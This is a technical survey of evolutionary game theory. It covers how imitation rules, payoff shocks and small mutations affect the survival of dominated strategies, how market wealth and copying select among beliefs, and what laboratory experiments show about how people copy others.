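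This example relies on people sometimes copying a worse performer. If they copy only better ones, nobody switches from 10 to 9, and the dominated strategy disappears. More generally, if agents compare payoffs in this way, the population can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, where no strictly dominated strategy is in use. A dominated strategy can therefore survive only if the population keeps moving. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that this happens in a specially constructed game with cycles. In their simulations, it also happens in rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that is a slightly worse copy of scissors. When the copy becomes rare, its users have fewer second draws and so are less likely to leave for rock, which makes up for its lower payoff.

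An advantage for common strategies can have a similar effect. Mertikopoulos and Viossat cite earlier work in which a bias towards conformity lets cooperation survive in the prisoner's dilemma, although defecting always gives a higher payoff.

Urbano Arellano and Wang adapt the second draw to their own model and find that the copying rule matters too. Their example has three options and two equally common contexts.

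| Option | Performance in context 1 | Performance in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

Option 3 is always slightly worse than option 2. If option 3 is rare and the other two each have half the population, it grows by about 6 per cent per period under proportional imitation with a copying probability of half the difference in performance. It gains users from option 1, whose many users often draw twice, and loses almost none to option 2, because a difference of 0.001 leads to copying in only one of 2,000 comparisons. The three options have a stable mixture with about a third of the population each.

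Under imitate-if-better, users of option 3 always switch when they see someone using option 2. When rare, option 3 now shrinks by about 37 per cent per period, and Urbano Arellano and Wang prove that it dies out. The cruder rule removes the worse option here because it responds to a tiny difference as strongly as to a large one.

### Shocks that hit all users of a strategy

Luck that affects each agent separately averages out in a large population, but some shocks affect everyone who uses the same strategy. Traffic on one road delays all the drivers who chose it, and a change in demand affects every firm with the same business plan. When the replicator dynamic includes such shocks, whether dominated strategies still disappear depends on whether strategies spread by reproduction or by copying.

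*Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) mainly models reproduction, where shocks multiply the number of people using a strategy, so variation lowers long-run growth. Suppose one group grows by 5 per cent every year, while another grows by 50 per cent in good years and shrinks by 30 per cent in bad ones. The second group has higher average growth, 10 per cent, but after one good year and one bad year it has grown by only 5 per cent in total, while the first has grown by more than 10 per cent. In the long run, the second group's share goes to zero.

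Cabrales proves that if the shocks are small enough, dominated strategies die out, and so do strategies that become dominated once others are gone. With a little experimentation, a dominated strategy remains rare most of the time, though a run of good luck can make it common for a while.

*Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) assumes that people copy successful strategies, so shocks change the shares directly. If two strategies have the same average payoff, the one with larger shocks dies out in the reproduction model. In the copying model, one of the two takes over, and each does so with a probability equal to its starting share, however large its shocks are.

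Random changes hurt whichever strategy is rare. If a strategy's share rises by a fifth, from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and then falls by a fifth, it ends at 0.96 per cent. This can protect a dominated strategy once it has become common, because the better strategy is then the rare one and has to overcome these losses. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that a dominated strategy is certain to die out if its payoff disadvantage is always more than half the sum of the two strategies' shock variances.

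If the dominated strategy's disadvantage is 0.01 and each strategy's shocks have a variance of 0.02 per unit of time, extinction is not guaranteed, because that would require a disadvantage above 0.02. If both strategies start with half the population, the dominated one has about an 18 per cent chance of taking over. In the reproduction model with the same figures, it always dies out, since the shocks lower both strategies' long-run growth equally.

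The comparison reverses if the better strategy has much larger shocks, say with a variance of 0.06. The better strategy then dies out in the reproduction model, but in the copying model it is still more likely than not to take over if both strategies start equally common.

Cabrales also derived an equation like that of Mertikopoulos and Viossat, for people who drop a strategy when its payoff falls below a fixed standard. It differs from the reproduction equation by one term, which can decide which strategy survives unless the shocks are small. Cabrales considered the term unimportant because it would change only how small the shocks must be, which is correct for small shocks.

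People can protect themselves from this noise by copying on the basis of total payoffs since the start. A dominated strategy's disadvantage then grows in proportion to time, while the random part of the total grows only with the square root of time. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated strategies die out under this rule, however large the shocks are.

### A small chain for rare experiments

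With two strategies and occasional experiments, the stationary distribution follows from a product of step probabilities. With three, this formula generally fails because a population can move between two states by many routes. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a shortcut for when experiments are very rare.

Without experiments, copying eventually makes the population uniform. When experiments are rare, a newly tried strategy either takes over or dies out long before the next experiment. The population therefore spends nearly all its time in uniform states, and at other times it usually has at most two strategies in use. To find the long-run distribution, one needs only a small Markov chain with one state per strategy. The chain moves from one state to another at the rate at which people try the new strategy, multiplied by the probability that it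 spreads from one person to the whole population.

Fudenberg and Imhof work through a game with three strict equilibria.

| Strategy | Payoff against 1 | Payoff against 2 | Payoff against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

They use the Moran process, with fitness equal to the average payoff. For ten agents, their formula gives these takeover probabilities:

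| Everyone plays | A lone 1 takes over | A lone 2 takes over | A lone 3 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| 2 | 1.68% | – | 4.63% |
| 3 | 2.63% | 0.33% | – |

Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that a lone user of j takes over a population of i users. If all experiments are equally likely, the time spent at all-1 is proportional to

T₂₁T₃₁ + T₂₁T₃₂ + T₃₁T₂₃

Each product corresponds to one way for the other two states to lead to all-1: both directly, all-3 through all-2, or all-2 through all-3. The products sum to about 0.00172. The corresponding sums for all-2 and all-3 are 0.00015 and 0.00053, so the population spends 72 per cent of its time at all-1, 6 per cent at all-2 and 22 per cent at all-3.

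With 50 agents, the population instead spends 92 per cent of its time at all-3 and 8 per cent at all-1. A lone user of strategy 3 among users of strategy 1 earns only 0.1 and usually disappears at once. But once about 31 per cent of the population uses strategy 3, it does better than strategy 1, and its lead then becomes large. The early disadvantage matters most in a small population, but in a larger one it is outweighed by the many later steps at which strategy 3 is ahead.

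The time a population spends in each state also depends on how often agents experiment there. If agents in an all-2 population experiment a hundredth as often as agents in other states, a population of ten spends 87 per cent of its time at all-2 instead of 6 per cent. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, such a fixed ratio would make no difference in the limit of rare experimentation, because leaving an equilibrium takes many simultaneous experiments. Here one experiment is enough, so a state that produces few experiments lasts much longer.

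The method also gives the long-run share of time spent at each of the three options that cycled without end in an infinite population. Suppose a large but finite number of agents revise one at a time, and each learner and role model face the same randomly drawn context. Option 3 beats option 1 in two thirds of comparisons, so a lone user of option 3 among users of option 1 takes over with probability 1/2. Option 2 takes over from option 3 with probability 2/7, and option 1 from option 2 with probability 2/3. Takeovers in the other direction almost never happen. The average stays at all-1, all-3 and all-2 are therefore in the ratio 2 to 3.5 to 1.5. The population still cycles, but it spends 29 per cent of its time at all-1, 50 per cent at all-3 and 21 per cent at all-2.

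The shortcut requires that a lone newcomer can take over from every uniform state, with at most one exception. The coordination game under imitate-if-better does not meet this condition, because leaving either uniform state takes two experimenters. *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof that also covers some processes in which not every state can be reached from every other.

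The shortcut also requires the time between experiments to be long compared with the time that two strategies can coexist. Hawks and doves can coexist for a very long time in a large population, so the shortcut is of little use there.

In *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) apply the method to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four strategies. One always cooperates and another always defects. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. *Win-stay, lose-shift* also cooperates first, and afterwards cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Agents usually copy better performers but sometimes copy worse ones.

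Always defecting is a strict equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite, so it is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. Yet if there are many rounds and the population is neither too small nor too large, agents cooperate most of the time. A few tit-for-tat players do well against defectors because they lose only the first round to a defector and cooperate with one another in every round. In a moderately sized population, chance produces enough of them fairly often.

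If win-stay, lose-shift can also resist defectors, the population spends about two thirds of its time at tit-for-tat and one third at win-stay, lose-shift. These two strategies and always cooperating earn the same against one another, so each replaces another by chance with equal probability. If always cooperating replaces tit-for-tat, defectors invade and tit-for-tat returns, so only a direct switch to win-stay, lose-shift ends tit-for-tat's predominance. Tit-for-tat can replace win-stay, lose-shift either directly or after unconditional cooperators and then defectors have taken over, so win-stay, lose-shift predominates for half as long at a time.

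If the population grows while the number of rounds stays fixed, always defecting wins in the long run. Tit-for-tat does better than defecting only once a fixed share of the population uses it, and in a very large population chance almost never produces that many users at once.

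## The selection of beliefs

A belief can gain influence because its holders grow richer or because other people adopt it. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) describes both processes with one replicator equation, in which the growing quantity can be either the traders' capital or the number of traders. But the two processes may favour different beliefs.

Suppose one of three states occurs each period, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Some people believe these probabilities (the *truth*), while others believe the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 (the *rival*). If the two groups bet against each other, wealth moves to those who believe the truth. If people copy the belief of anyone who did better, the rival can take over.

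### Growth of wealth

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give an example of a market in which traders bet on the next state. Each security pays 1 if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. All traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Such a trader does best by consuming a fixed fraction of her wealth each period and dividing the rest among the securities in proportion to her beliefs. A trader with the true belief puts 40 per cent of her investment on state 1, and a trader with the rival belief puts 20 per cent on it.

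The price of each security is the average probability that traders give to its state, weighted by their wealth. If the two groups are equally rich, the price for state 1 is 0.3. When state 1 occurs, the truth's share of total wealth rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4/0.3, or two thirds. In general,

new share = old share × probability the belief gave to the state that occurred / average probability

This is the discrete replicator equation with a probability in place of a payoff, the form Norman found for shares of consumption. It is also Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who is unsure which of several theories is right multiplies each theory's probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then divides by the average. If wealth shares and the Bayesian's probabilities start out equal, they stay equal, and market prices match her forecasts. The market as a whole therefore follows Bayesian learning,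 even though each trader's beliefs stay fixed in this example.

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), a statistics paper, describes Bayesian updating as an especially simple replicator equation. A theory's success depends on random events but not on how much weight other theories have, so the cycles seen in rock-paper-scissors cannot arise.

| State | Truth | Rival | Wealth of the truth's holders relative to the rival's |
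|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Doubles |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Falls by a quarter |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Falls by a quarter |

The rival's holders gain in 60 per cent of periods, but they lose more in the others. If state 1 occurs in 40 of 100 periods, two groups that start with equal wealth end up with wealth in the ratio 2⁴⁰ × 0.75⁶⁰, or about 35,000 to 1 in favour of those who hold the true belief.

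The *relative entropy* of a belief measures how far it is from the true probabilities. It is the sum, over all states, of the state's true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. The rival's relative entropy is 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75, or about 0.105. Relative entropy is zero for the true belief and positive for every other.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives the long-run result for traders with fixed beliefs. The logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth grows each period, on average, by the difference between their beliefs' relative entropies. The trader whose belief has the lowest relative entropy therefore ends up with all the wealth. If every trader is wrong, prices converge to the least inaccurate belief and so remain wrong.

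Luck can delay the selection of the true belief. From an equal start, holders of the rival belief have a 17 per cent chance of being ahead after ten periods and a 1.5 per cent chance after 100. These figures don't depend on the number of traders, because luck averages out over time rather than across people, so even a market with only two traders selects the true belief.

### What the market result needs

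Logarithmic utility makes the replicator equation exact, but which trader wins often does not depend on it. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, recalls a result by Blume and Easley for traders who all follow the same savings rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome eventually own everything, but if nobody does so, the most accurate traders may not be the most prosperous. Sandroni's own theorem, as Dindo and Massari (2019) state it in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, covers traders who choose their own savings. If they are equally patient, a trader's consumption goes to zero whenever someone else is more accurate, whatever their attitudes to risk.

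This happens because each trader buys consumption for a possible future until its marginal utility, multiplied by the probability she gives that future, is proportional to its price. Everyone faces the same prices. Suppose the events that occur were 35,000 times as probable under the truth as under the rival. Someone who believed the rival bought so little consumption for this case that the ratio of her marginal utility to that of someone who believed the truth is 35,000 times its initial value. If the economy's total consumption is bounded, this ratio can grow without limit only if her consumption approaches zero.

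A trader's patience can make up for errors in her beliefs. In Blume and Easley's model, her long-run survival depends on the logarithm of her discount factor minus her relative entropy, and any trader whose total is below the highest vanishes. The discount factor is the weight she gives to next period's utility relative to this period's. If traders who believe the truth have a discount factor of 0.85, traders who believe the rival will outlast them if their own discount factor is above 0.944, because they save enough more to cover their losing bets. Prices then converge to the rival.

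Traders must also be able to bet on every state. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors when markets are complete in this sense, but that this result can fail when they are not. For example, the truth and the rival each treat states 2 and 3 as equally likely, so if traders could bet only on state 2 against state 3, the two groups would agree on the odds, and the holders of the truth could not profit from the rival's error.

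*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds that with a continuum of traders, lucky traders with wrong beliefs can survive while accurate ones do not, though prices still become efficient. Dindo and Massari let traders give some weight to the market's forecast. Suppose two states are equally likely, one trader's private opinion gives state A a probability of 0.6, the other's gives it 0.4, and each trader averages her opinion with the market price. If the first trader becomes very rich, the price approaches 0.6. The second trader's belief then approaches the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is the true probability of 0.5, so she starts to win back wealth. Neither trader vanishes, and the price is more accurate in the long run than either private opinion.

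### Traders who learn

Easley and colleagues also ask which ways of learning survive in a market. A Bayesian who starts with a finite list of theories that includes the truth loses only a limited amount while learning which is right, so she survives even against someone who knew the truth from the start. A Bayesian who starts by considering every possible set of probabilities has more to learn, and against the same opponent her share of wealth goes to zero, though she does far better than someone who holds the rival belief. For example, with three states that each occur as often as expected, a learner who initially gives equal weight to all possibilities has about 1/43 of her opponent's wealth after 100 periods and about 1/420 after 1,000.

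If the truth is not on the Bayesian's short list of theories, she settles on the closest one and keeps losing at a constant rate. Traders who use *no-regret learning*, a family of methods from computer science that assumes no particular set of theories, will then drive her out. These methods keep a trader's shortfall against the best fixed investment in hindsight growing more slowly than time. But if the Bayesian's list includes the truth, the no-regret learner vanishes even when the learner's shortfall grows only with the logarithm of time.

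Success can also make a market or a Bayesian slow to react. After 100 typical periods, the rival's share is only about 1/35,000. If the rival's probabilities then became the true ones, its holders' log relative wealth would grow by about 0.092 per period, and they would need about 114 periods to catch up. The longer the old probabilities had lasted, the longer this would take. Easley and colleagues propose a small change to Bayes' rule that keeps every theory's weight from becoming negligible. With a minimum weight of 1 per cent, the recovery would take about 50 periods however long the earlier phase had lasted. The minimum weight has much the same effect as experimentation in a population of copiers.

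### When beliefs affect the truth

In many economies, what people expect affects what happens. Norman gives an example with two possible states and two consumers who start equally rich. One consumer always assigns probability 0.6 to state 0, and the other always assigns probability 0.6 to state 1. The state that the consumption-weighted average belief favours occurs with probability 0.6. If the average belief is evenly balanced, state 0 occurs with probability 0.6.

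The richer consumer's belief is correct, which tends to make her richer still. The true probabilities vary, so neither belief has a fixed relative entropy that could determine the winner in advance. If state 0 occurs first, the consumer who believes in it eventually takes over with a probability of about 73 per cent, and if state 1 occurs first, the other consumer does so with a probability of 60 per cent.

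The same method can select among equilibria of a whole economy. In a standard monetary model, Norman finds that one form of inflation targeting makes the market select beliefs that lead to the central bank's target rather than to a trap in which interest rates are stuck at zero.

### Copying the belief that did better

Urbano Arellano and Wang study how copying selects beliefs in an insurance economy. Each person draws her own income state every period and buys claims that pay out in different states, in proportion to her beliefs. She then compares her result with that of someone who drew the same state. The person who gave this state a higher probability always does better, because she bought more claims on it.

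In the three-state example, the rival does better in states 2 and 3, which together have a probability of 0.6. Under imitate-if-better, a holder of the truth who meets a holder of the rival therefore switches 60 per cent of the time, and the reverse switch happens 40 per cent of the time. The rival's share, y, grows by 0.2 × y(1 − y) per period. Starting from 1 per cent, it passes 50 per cent after 25 periods and 99 per cent after 46.

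Both processes start from the same beliefs and probabilities. Someone who holds the true belief earns twice as much as someone who holds the rival belief in state 1, and only a quarter less in the other two states. The true belief therefore gives the higher earnings less often, but by a larger margin. Growth of wealth depends on the size of these differences, while imitate-if-better depends only on who earned more.

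Selection by wealth and selection by copying also eliminate beliefs in different senses. Under selection by wealth, half the population may still hold the losing belief long after it has stopped affecting prices. Under selection by copying, everyone who held the losing belief has abandoned it but is still in the market.

### The effect of the payoff scale

Proportional imitation takes the size of a win into account, but whether it restores the truth depends on how people measure success. Suppose prices are fair, meaning each security's price is the true probability of its state. A unit invested according to the rival belief then returns 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 in state 1 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 in states 2 and 3, while a unit invested according to the truth always returns 1. The table shows three measures of success that Urbano Arellano and Wang compare.

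| What people compare | Rival in state 1 | Rival in states 2 and 3 | Rival's average | Truth's average | Proportional imitation selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Logarithm of return | −0.69 | 0.29 | −0.105 | 0 | Truth |
| Square of return | 0.25 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1 | Rival |

At fair prices, every bet returns its stake on average, so copying based on raw returns favours no belief. Taking logarithms of returns gives large losses more weight. A belief's average log return is minus its relative entropy, so copying then selects the same belief as the market does. Squaring returns gives large wins more weight, and copying then selects, from any set of beliefs, the one furthest from the truth as measured by chi-square divergence.

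The logarithm is arguably the right measure for someone who reinvests her winnings, because the logarithms of her returns add up to her long-run growth. But people who compare incomes or portfolios may not use logarithms, and the replicator dynamic alone does not determine which measure they use. Under imitate-if-better, the choice makes no difference because all three measures rank any two results the same way, but here that rule selects the rival.

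Urbano Arellano and Wang have another reason for assuming that people see only who did better. Someone who could measure her own return at fair prices would not need to copy anyone, because she could work out the true probabilities herself. For example, if she gave state 1 a probability of 0.2 and received a return of 0.5 when it occurred, she could work out that its true probability was 0.4. Once she had experienced every state, she would know the true probability of each.

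### Separate states and a shared state

In the insurance economy, each person has her own state, so luck averages out across the population every period. In the market example, all traders face the same state, and this difference affects both kinds of selection.

Suppose that everyone faces the same state and that people copy a better performer with probability c. When the rival is rare, its share is multiplied by about 1 + c in states 2 and 3 and by about 1 − c in state 1. Over many periods it grows only if

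0.6 × ln(1 + c) + 0.4 × ln(1 − c) > 0

which is true when c is below about 0.39. At c = 0.5, the rare rival's expected share still rises by 10 per cent per period, but its typical growth is negative, at about −3 per cent. As with the payoff shocks described earlier, large swings hurt whichever belief is rare. Frequent copying thus protects a population in which nearly everyone holds the truth.

It equally protects a population that holds the rival belief. A rare truth gains only 40 per cent of the time, so it shrinks on average at every value of c. The rival can invade from a small share when c is below 0.39. Above that value, neither belief can invade from a small share, and the outcome depends on the starting shares and on chance.

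Wealth selection works differently when each trader bets on a separate state of her own at fair prices. The rival belief then earns an average return of 1, the same as the truth. In a very large population, the rival's holders as a group keep their share of total wealth. Yet after 100 periods the typical holder has only about 1/35,000 of her original wealth, because a few lucky holders have nearly all of the group's wealth. The truth therefore has an advantage in a market only if traders bet on a shared state, or if we track the wealth of individual traders rather than the total for everyone who holds the same belief.

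### Many states and many beliefs

The three-state example was chosen so that the true belief would lose. To find out how typical it is, Urbano Arellano and Wang draw the competing beliefs at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. As before, a Condorcet winner takes over from every mixed start.

If the number of beliefs is fixed and one of them is true, the probability that the true belief wins approaches one as the number of states grows. A random belief gives far too much probability to a few states and, because probabilities add up to one, too little to most of the others. With many states, the ones whose probability it overestimates together occur, on average, at most about 37 per cent of the time. With 100 equally likely states, a random rival matches or beats the true belief less than once in 1,000 draws.

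The truth beats random rival beliefs more easily than well-chosen ones, and Urbano Arellano and Wang note that their result need not hold for beliefs drawn in another way. With 100 equally likely states, someone could take a little probability from 49 of them and spread it over the other 51. This belief does better than the truth 51 per cent of the time, however small the change. Beliefs that are slightly wrong in similar ways might therefore compete better against the truth than wild guesses do.

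If the number of states is fixed and the number of beliefs grows, the result reverses. The population almost certainly never settles down if no state has a probability of one half or more and no group of states has a probability of exactly one half. This holds even if the truth is among the beliefs. With three states, a random belief beats any given belief with a probability of at least one third, so few beliefs remain unbeaten when there are many others. With 20 beliefs, including the truth, the probability that some belief beats all the others is at most 1.3 per cent.

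### Waves of optimism and pessimism

Keynes wrote in 1936 of waves of optimism and pessimism in markets. Copying can produce such waves even when the true probabilities never change and some people know them. In the example below, the four states are ordered from lowest to highest income.

| Belief | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
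| Truth | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Optimism | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The optimist underestimates the chance that income will fall below any given level, and the pessimist overestimates it. Economists call this ranking *first-order stochastic dominance*. Optimism does better than the truth in states 3 and 4, which occur 60 per cent of the time. Pessimism does better than optimism in states 1, 2 and 3, which occur 65 per cent of the time. The truth does better than pessimism in states 2 and 4, which also occur 65 per cent of the time. The population therefore moves from truth to optimism, then to pessimism, and back to truth. As with the cycling options described earlier, each stay near one belief eventually lasts longer than the one before.

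The optimist's errors are small, with a relative entropy of about 0.002. In a market with a shared state, the optimists' wealth would take about 350 periods to halve relative to that of people who know the truth. Under imitate-if-better, optimists who are rare among people who know the truth increase by 20 per cent per period. Copying can therefore spread a nearly harmless error long before losses have much effect.

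Urbano Arellano and Wang show that beliefs arbitrarily close to the truth can form such a cycle if the probabilities of the median income state and the rarer of the two extreme states add up to less than one half. This requires at least four states. In the example, the median state is state 3, and the sum is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35.

Waves cannot arise if the beliefs satisfy a stricter ranking, in which the optimist's probability divided by the pessimist's never falls as income rises. Barring ties, the population then converges on whichever belief gives the median income state the highest probability, so the truth wins only when every other belief underestimates that state's probability. This explains the original three-state example if its states run from low to high income, because the median state is then state 2, to which the rival belief gives 0.4 and the truth only 0.3.

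### What a finite population adds

Suppose that N people revise their beliefs one at a time, and that each learner and role model face the same randomly drawn state. When someone who believes the truth and someone who believes the rival compare results, the rival wins with probability 0.6. On average, the population moves toward the rival, but a single convert may switch back before anyone copies her. In a large population that believes the truth, one person who believes the rival eventually converts everyone with probability 1/3. One person who believes the truth among nine who believe the rival converts everyone with probability 0.009.

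If people rarely experiment with the other belief, and are equally likely to do so whichever belief they hold, a population of ten therefore holds the rival belief about 38 times as long as the true one. Each additional person multiplies this ratio by 1.5. Chance can preserve the truth for a while, but in the long run a larger population holds the rival for a larger share of the time.

Without experimentation, every wave of sentiment also ends in a finite population, because copying eventually makes everyone agree. Urbano Arellano and Wang regard this as a reason to study infinite populations, since such agreement may depend on extremely rare events, such as everyone drawing the same state. That reason is less convincing for their cycles, because each cycle brings the share of people holding the rarest belief closer to zero. In a population of 10,000, the last few holders of that belief may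 soon switch by ordinary chance. If pessimism disappears this way, nothing prevents optimism from permanently replacing the true belief.

Rare experimentation would restart the waves. If we follow only the moves between uniform states, we find that everyone in a large population holds the true belief about 41 per cent of the time, the optimistic belief just under 30 per cent of the time, and the pessimistic belief equally often.

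### Wrong models that survive learning

Learning from data does not always remove an error. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study people who consider only some of the possible explanations for what they see. The set of explanations a person considers is her *model*. People in each generation find the explanation in their model that best fits the previous generation's experience, then act on it. Models spread, through reproduction or imitation, when they lead to actions with higher payoffs.

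In one example, sellers charge a price of either 2 or 10. On average, they sell 42 units minus four times the price, so they bring in 68 from 34 units at the low price and 20 from 2 units at the high price. But the sellers assume that demand at a price of zero is at most 40, and that each extra unit of price reduces sales by at most 3⅓. Under the best fit within these limits, both prices seem to bring in about 66.7, so some sellers charge 2 and others charge 10.

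Now a few sellers allow slightly wider limits. What they learn depends on how many people charge each price:

- If 35 of every 36 sellers charge 2, most of the data show slightly higher sales than the old model predicts. The newcomers conclude that demand is higher than they thought and charge 10. They earn 20, while the others average 66.7, so the wider model dies out.
- If 90 per cent charge 2, there are more data on the high price, at which sales are much lower than predicted. The newcomers conclude that customers are more sensitive to price and all charge 2. They earn 68, while the others average 63.2, so the wider model spreads.

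The dividing line is about 97 per cent. In this example, the error therefore persists only when few sellers act on it and its average cost is small. The wider model fits the data better in both cases, but a better fit helps only if it leads to a better action. In a market of traders with logarithmic utility, a better fit always helps, because a belief's long-run growth depends directly on how well it fits.

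A wrong model can also fit everything that people observe. If everyone hunts hare and believes that not even two hunters can catch a stag, nobody tries, and no evidence contradicts them. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that no wider model can displace the wrong one in such a situation, even if it includes the truth, unless someone experiments for other reasons. In other situations, newcomers can correct an error even if their unusual actions earn less, because the results show holders of the old model what to do instead.

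People may also compare models by how well they predict outcomes, rather than copying whoever earns more. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba finds that some wrong models can persist even when people compare them with the correct one and have unlimited data. Whether a model persists depends on how well it predicts the outcomes that arise when people act on it, and on how firmly its holders initially hold beliefs that lead to those outcomes. A simple wrong model whose holders start with firm beliefs can be more robust than a complex correct one.

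When people play against each other, those with a wrong model may earn more than those with the correct one, because the wrong model changes how opponents respond. He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, use the example of two competing firms that each receive a private signal about demand and then choose how much to produce. A firm can gain by committing to high output, because its rival will then produce less.

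Suppose a firm overestimates how closely its rival's signal matches its own. After good news it expects the rival to produce a lot, so it produces less than it would with correct beliefs. But if the firm also learns from prices, it sees them fall less than its overestimate of the rival's output would imply. It concludes that output has little effect on price, and produces more. This second effect is stronger, so a firm that learns ends up producing more than it would with correct beliefs, which raises its profit against rivals whose beliefs are correct.

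A fixed wrong belief might help in one market and hurt in another, but people whose wrong model leaves room for learning can adapt to each. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2025) give conditions under which only wrong models that allow such learning can displace the correct one. They also find that newcomers with a wrong model may do well against the existing population only when there are many newcomers, because what they infer depends on whom they meet. Such a model can have a threshold, like standard B in the coordination game, and spread only once enough people hold it.

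## What experiments show about how people copy

Laboratory experiments have tested four assumptions behind the copying rules. The first two hold as tendencies: people tend to copy only those who did better, and they tend to copy more often when the payoff difference is larger. Whether people compare single realised outcomes, as the third assumes, depends on what they can see. The fourth assumption, that people seldom switch for any other reason, is often far from true.

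### Switching in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a grid with joined edges, and chose each round whether to cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Students could compare their earnings with their neighbours'. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for 25 rounds, and in the other ten they changed every round.

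The researchers compared 5,760 decisions from the fixed groups with a simple rule, in which each player uses whichever strategy earned the most among themselves and their neighbours. At first, 62 per cent of decisions fitted the rule. The share that did not fit fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round, from 38 per cent to roughly 16 per cent by the end.

The 62 per cent figure overstates how much people imitated, because with only two strategies a random choice fits the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore assume that for every random choice that broke the rule, another agreed with it by chance. On that assumption, imitation accounts for 24 per cent of decisions at the start and nearly 70 per cent at the end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) puts the share that imitation cannot explain at up to 38 per cent,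 but on the same assumption that share was 76 per cent at the start.

The clearest evidence of switching without a payoff reason comes from students whose neighbours had all made the same choice as they had. These students had no different choice to copy, yet defectors switched 25 per cent of the time (1,400 cases) and cooperators 28 per cent of the time (only 45 cases). Some of this switching may not have been random, since a cooperator surrounded by cooperators might defect in the hope of earning €1.60, the most anyone could get.

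Students who had someone to copy were more likely to switch the more that person had earned. But they also copied people who had earned no more than they had. According to the curves that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, a cooperator switched about 66 per cent of the time and a defector about 48 per cent when the best neighbour using the other strategy had earned the same amount. Under both imitate-if-better and proportional imitation, nobody would copy at equal payoffs.

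So much switching outweighed the effect of the grid. No stable clusters of cooperators formed, although theorists had expected fixed neighbours to produce them. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined in much the same way whether neighbours were fixed or changing. Simulated agents that mixed imitation with random choice at the fitted rates reproduced the decline. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory has concentrated on the opposite case, in which new strategies appear rarely.

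### Imitation or habit?

A player's choices can fit an imitation rule even if she ignores everyone else. Suppose the rule is to copy the best-earning neighbour, who defects in 80 per cent of rounds. A player who defects equally often, but without looking at her neighbours, will match the rule in 68 per cent of rounds. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) ran a prisoner's dilemma with 169 students in Madrid, and over 70 per cent of actions looked like imitation of the best-earning neighbour. They doubted that the players were using the rule, because chance could produce a similar figure.

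In the experiment reported in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, groups of 16 played for 50 rounds on the same kind of grid as Traulsen's students. Some groups saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, while others saw only the choices. Players who saw payoffs copied their more successful neighbours, especially when the difference in payoffs was large. This is better evidence of copying than a match rate, since habitual defectors would behave the same way in both treatments.

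*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) also found spontaneous switching. Players with no one to copy switched less often as the game went on, but the rate stayed substantial whether or not they played on a grid.

### Whom people observe

The experiments so far let people see only those they were playing against. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) varied whom subjects could see. Their 162 subjects played for 60 rounds in populations of nine. Each round, they played in markets of three, and each chose one of five letters that stood for output levels between 20 and 40. More output lowered the price for all three, but subjects knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and those of two others.

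Suppose two firms each produce 30 and a third produces 40. The third earns 800 and its rivals earn 600 each, so anyone who compares firms within this market will conclude that high output pays. Yet the third firm would have earned 900 by producing 30. Someone could discover this by looking at another market where all three firms produced 30.

In this game, the outcome depends more on whom people copy than on exactly how they copy. Apesteguia and colleagues show that, for a wide class of copying rules, people who copy their rivals should end up producing 40, where everyone earns nothing. Those who copy people in the same role elsewhere should end up at the Nash equilibrium, where everyone produces 30 and earns 900.

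| Whose results subjects saw | Average profit of simulated imitators, rounds 31–60 | Average profit of subjects, rounds 31–60 | Choices of an action not in view | Rise in chance of copying the best, per 100 points of payoff difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role in other markets | 855 | 805 | 41.5% | 2.5 percentage points |
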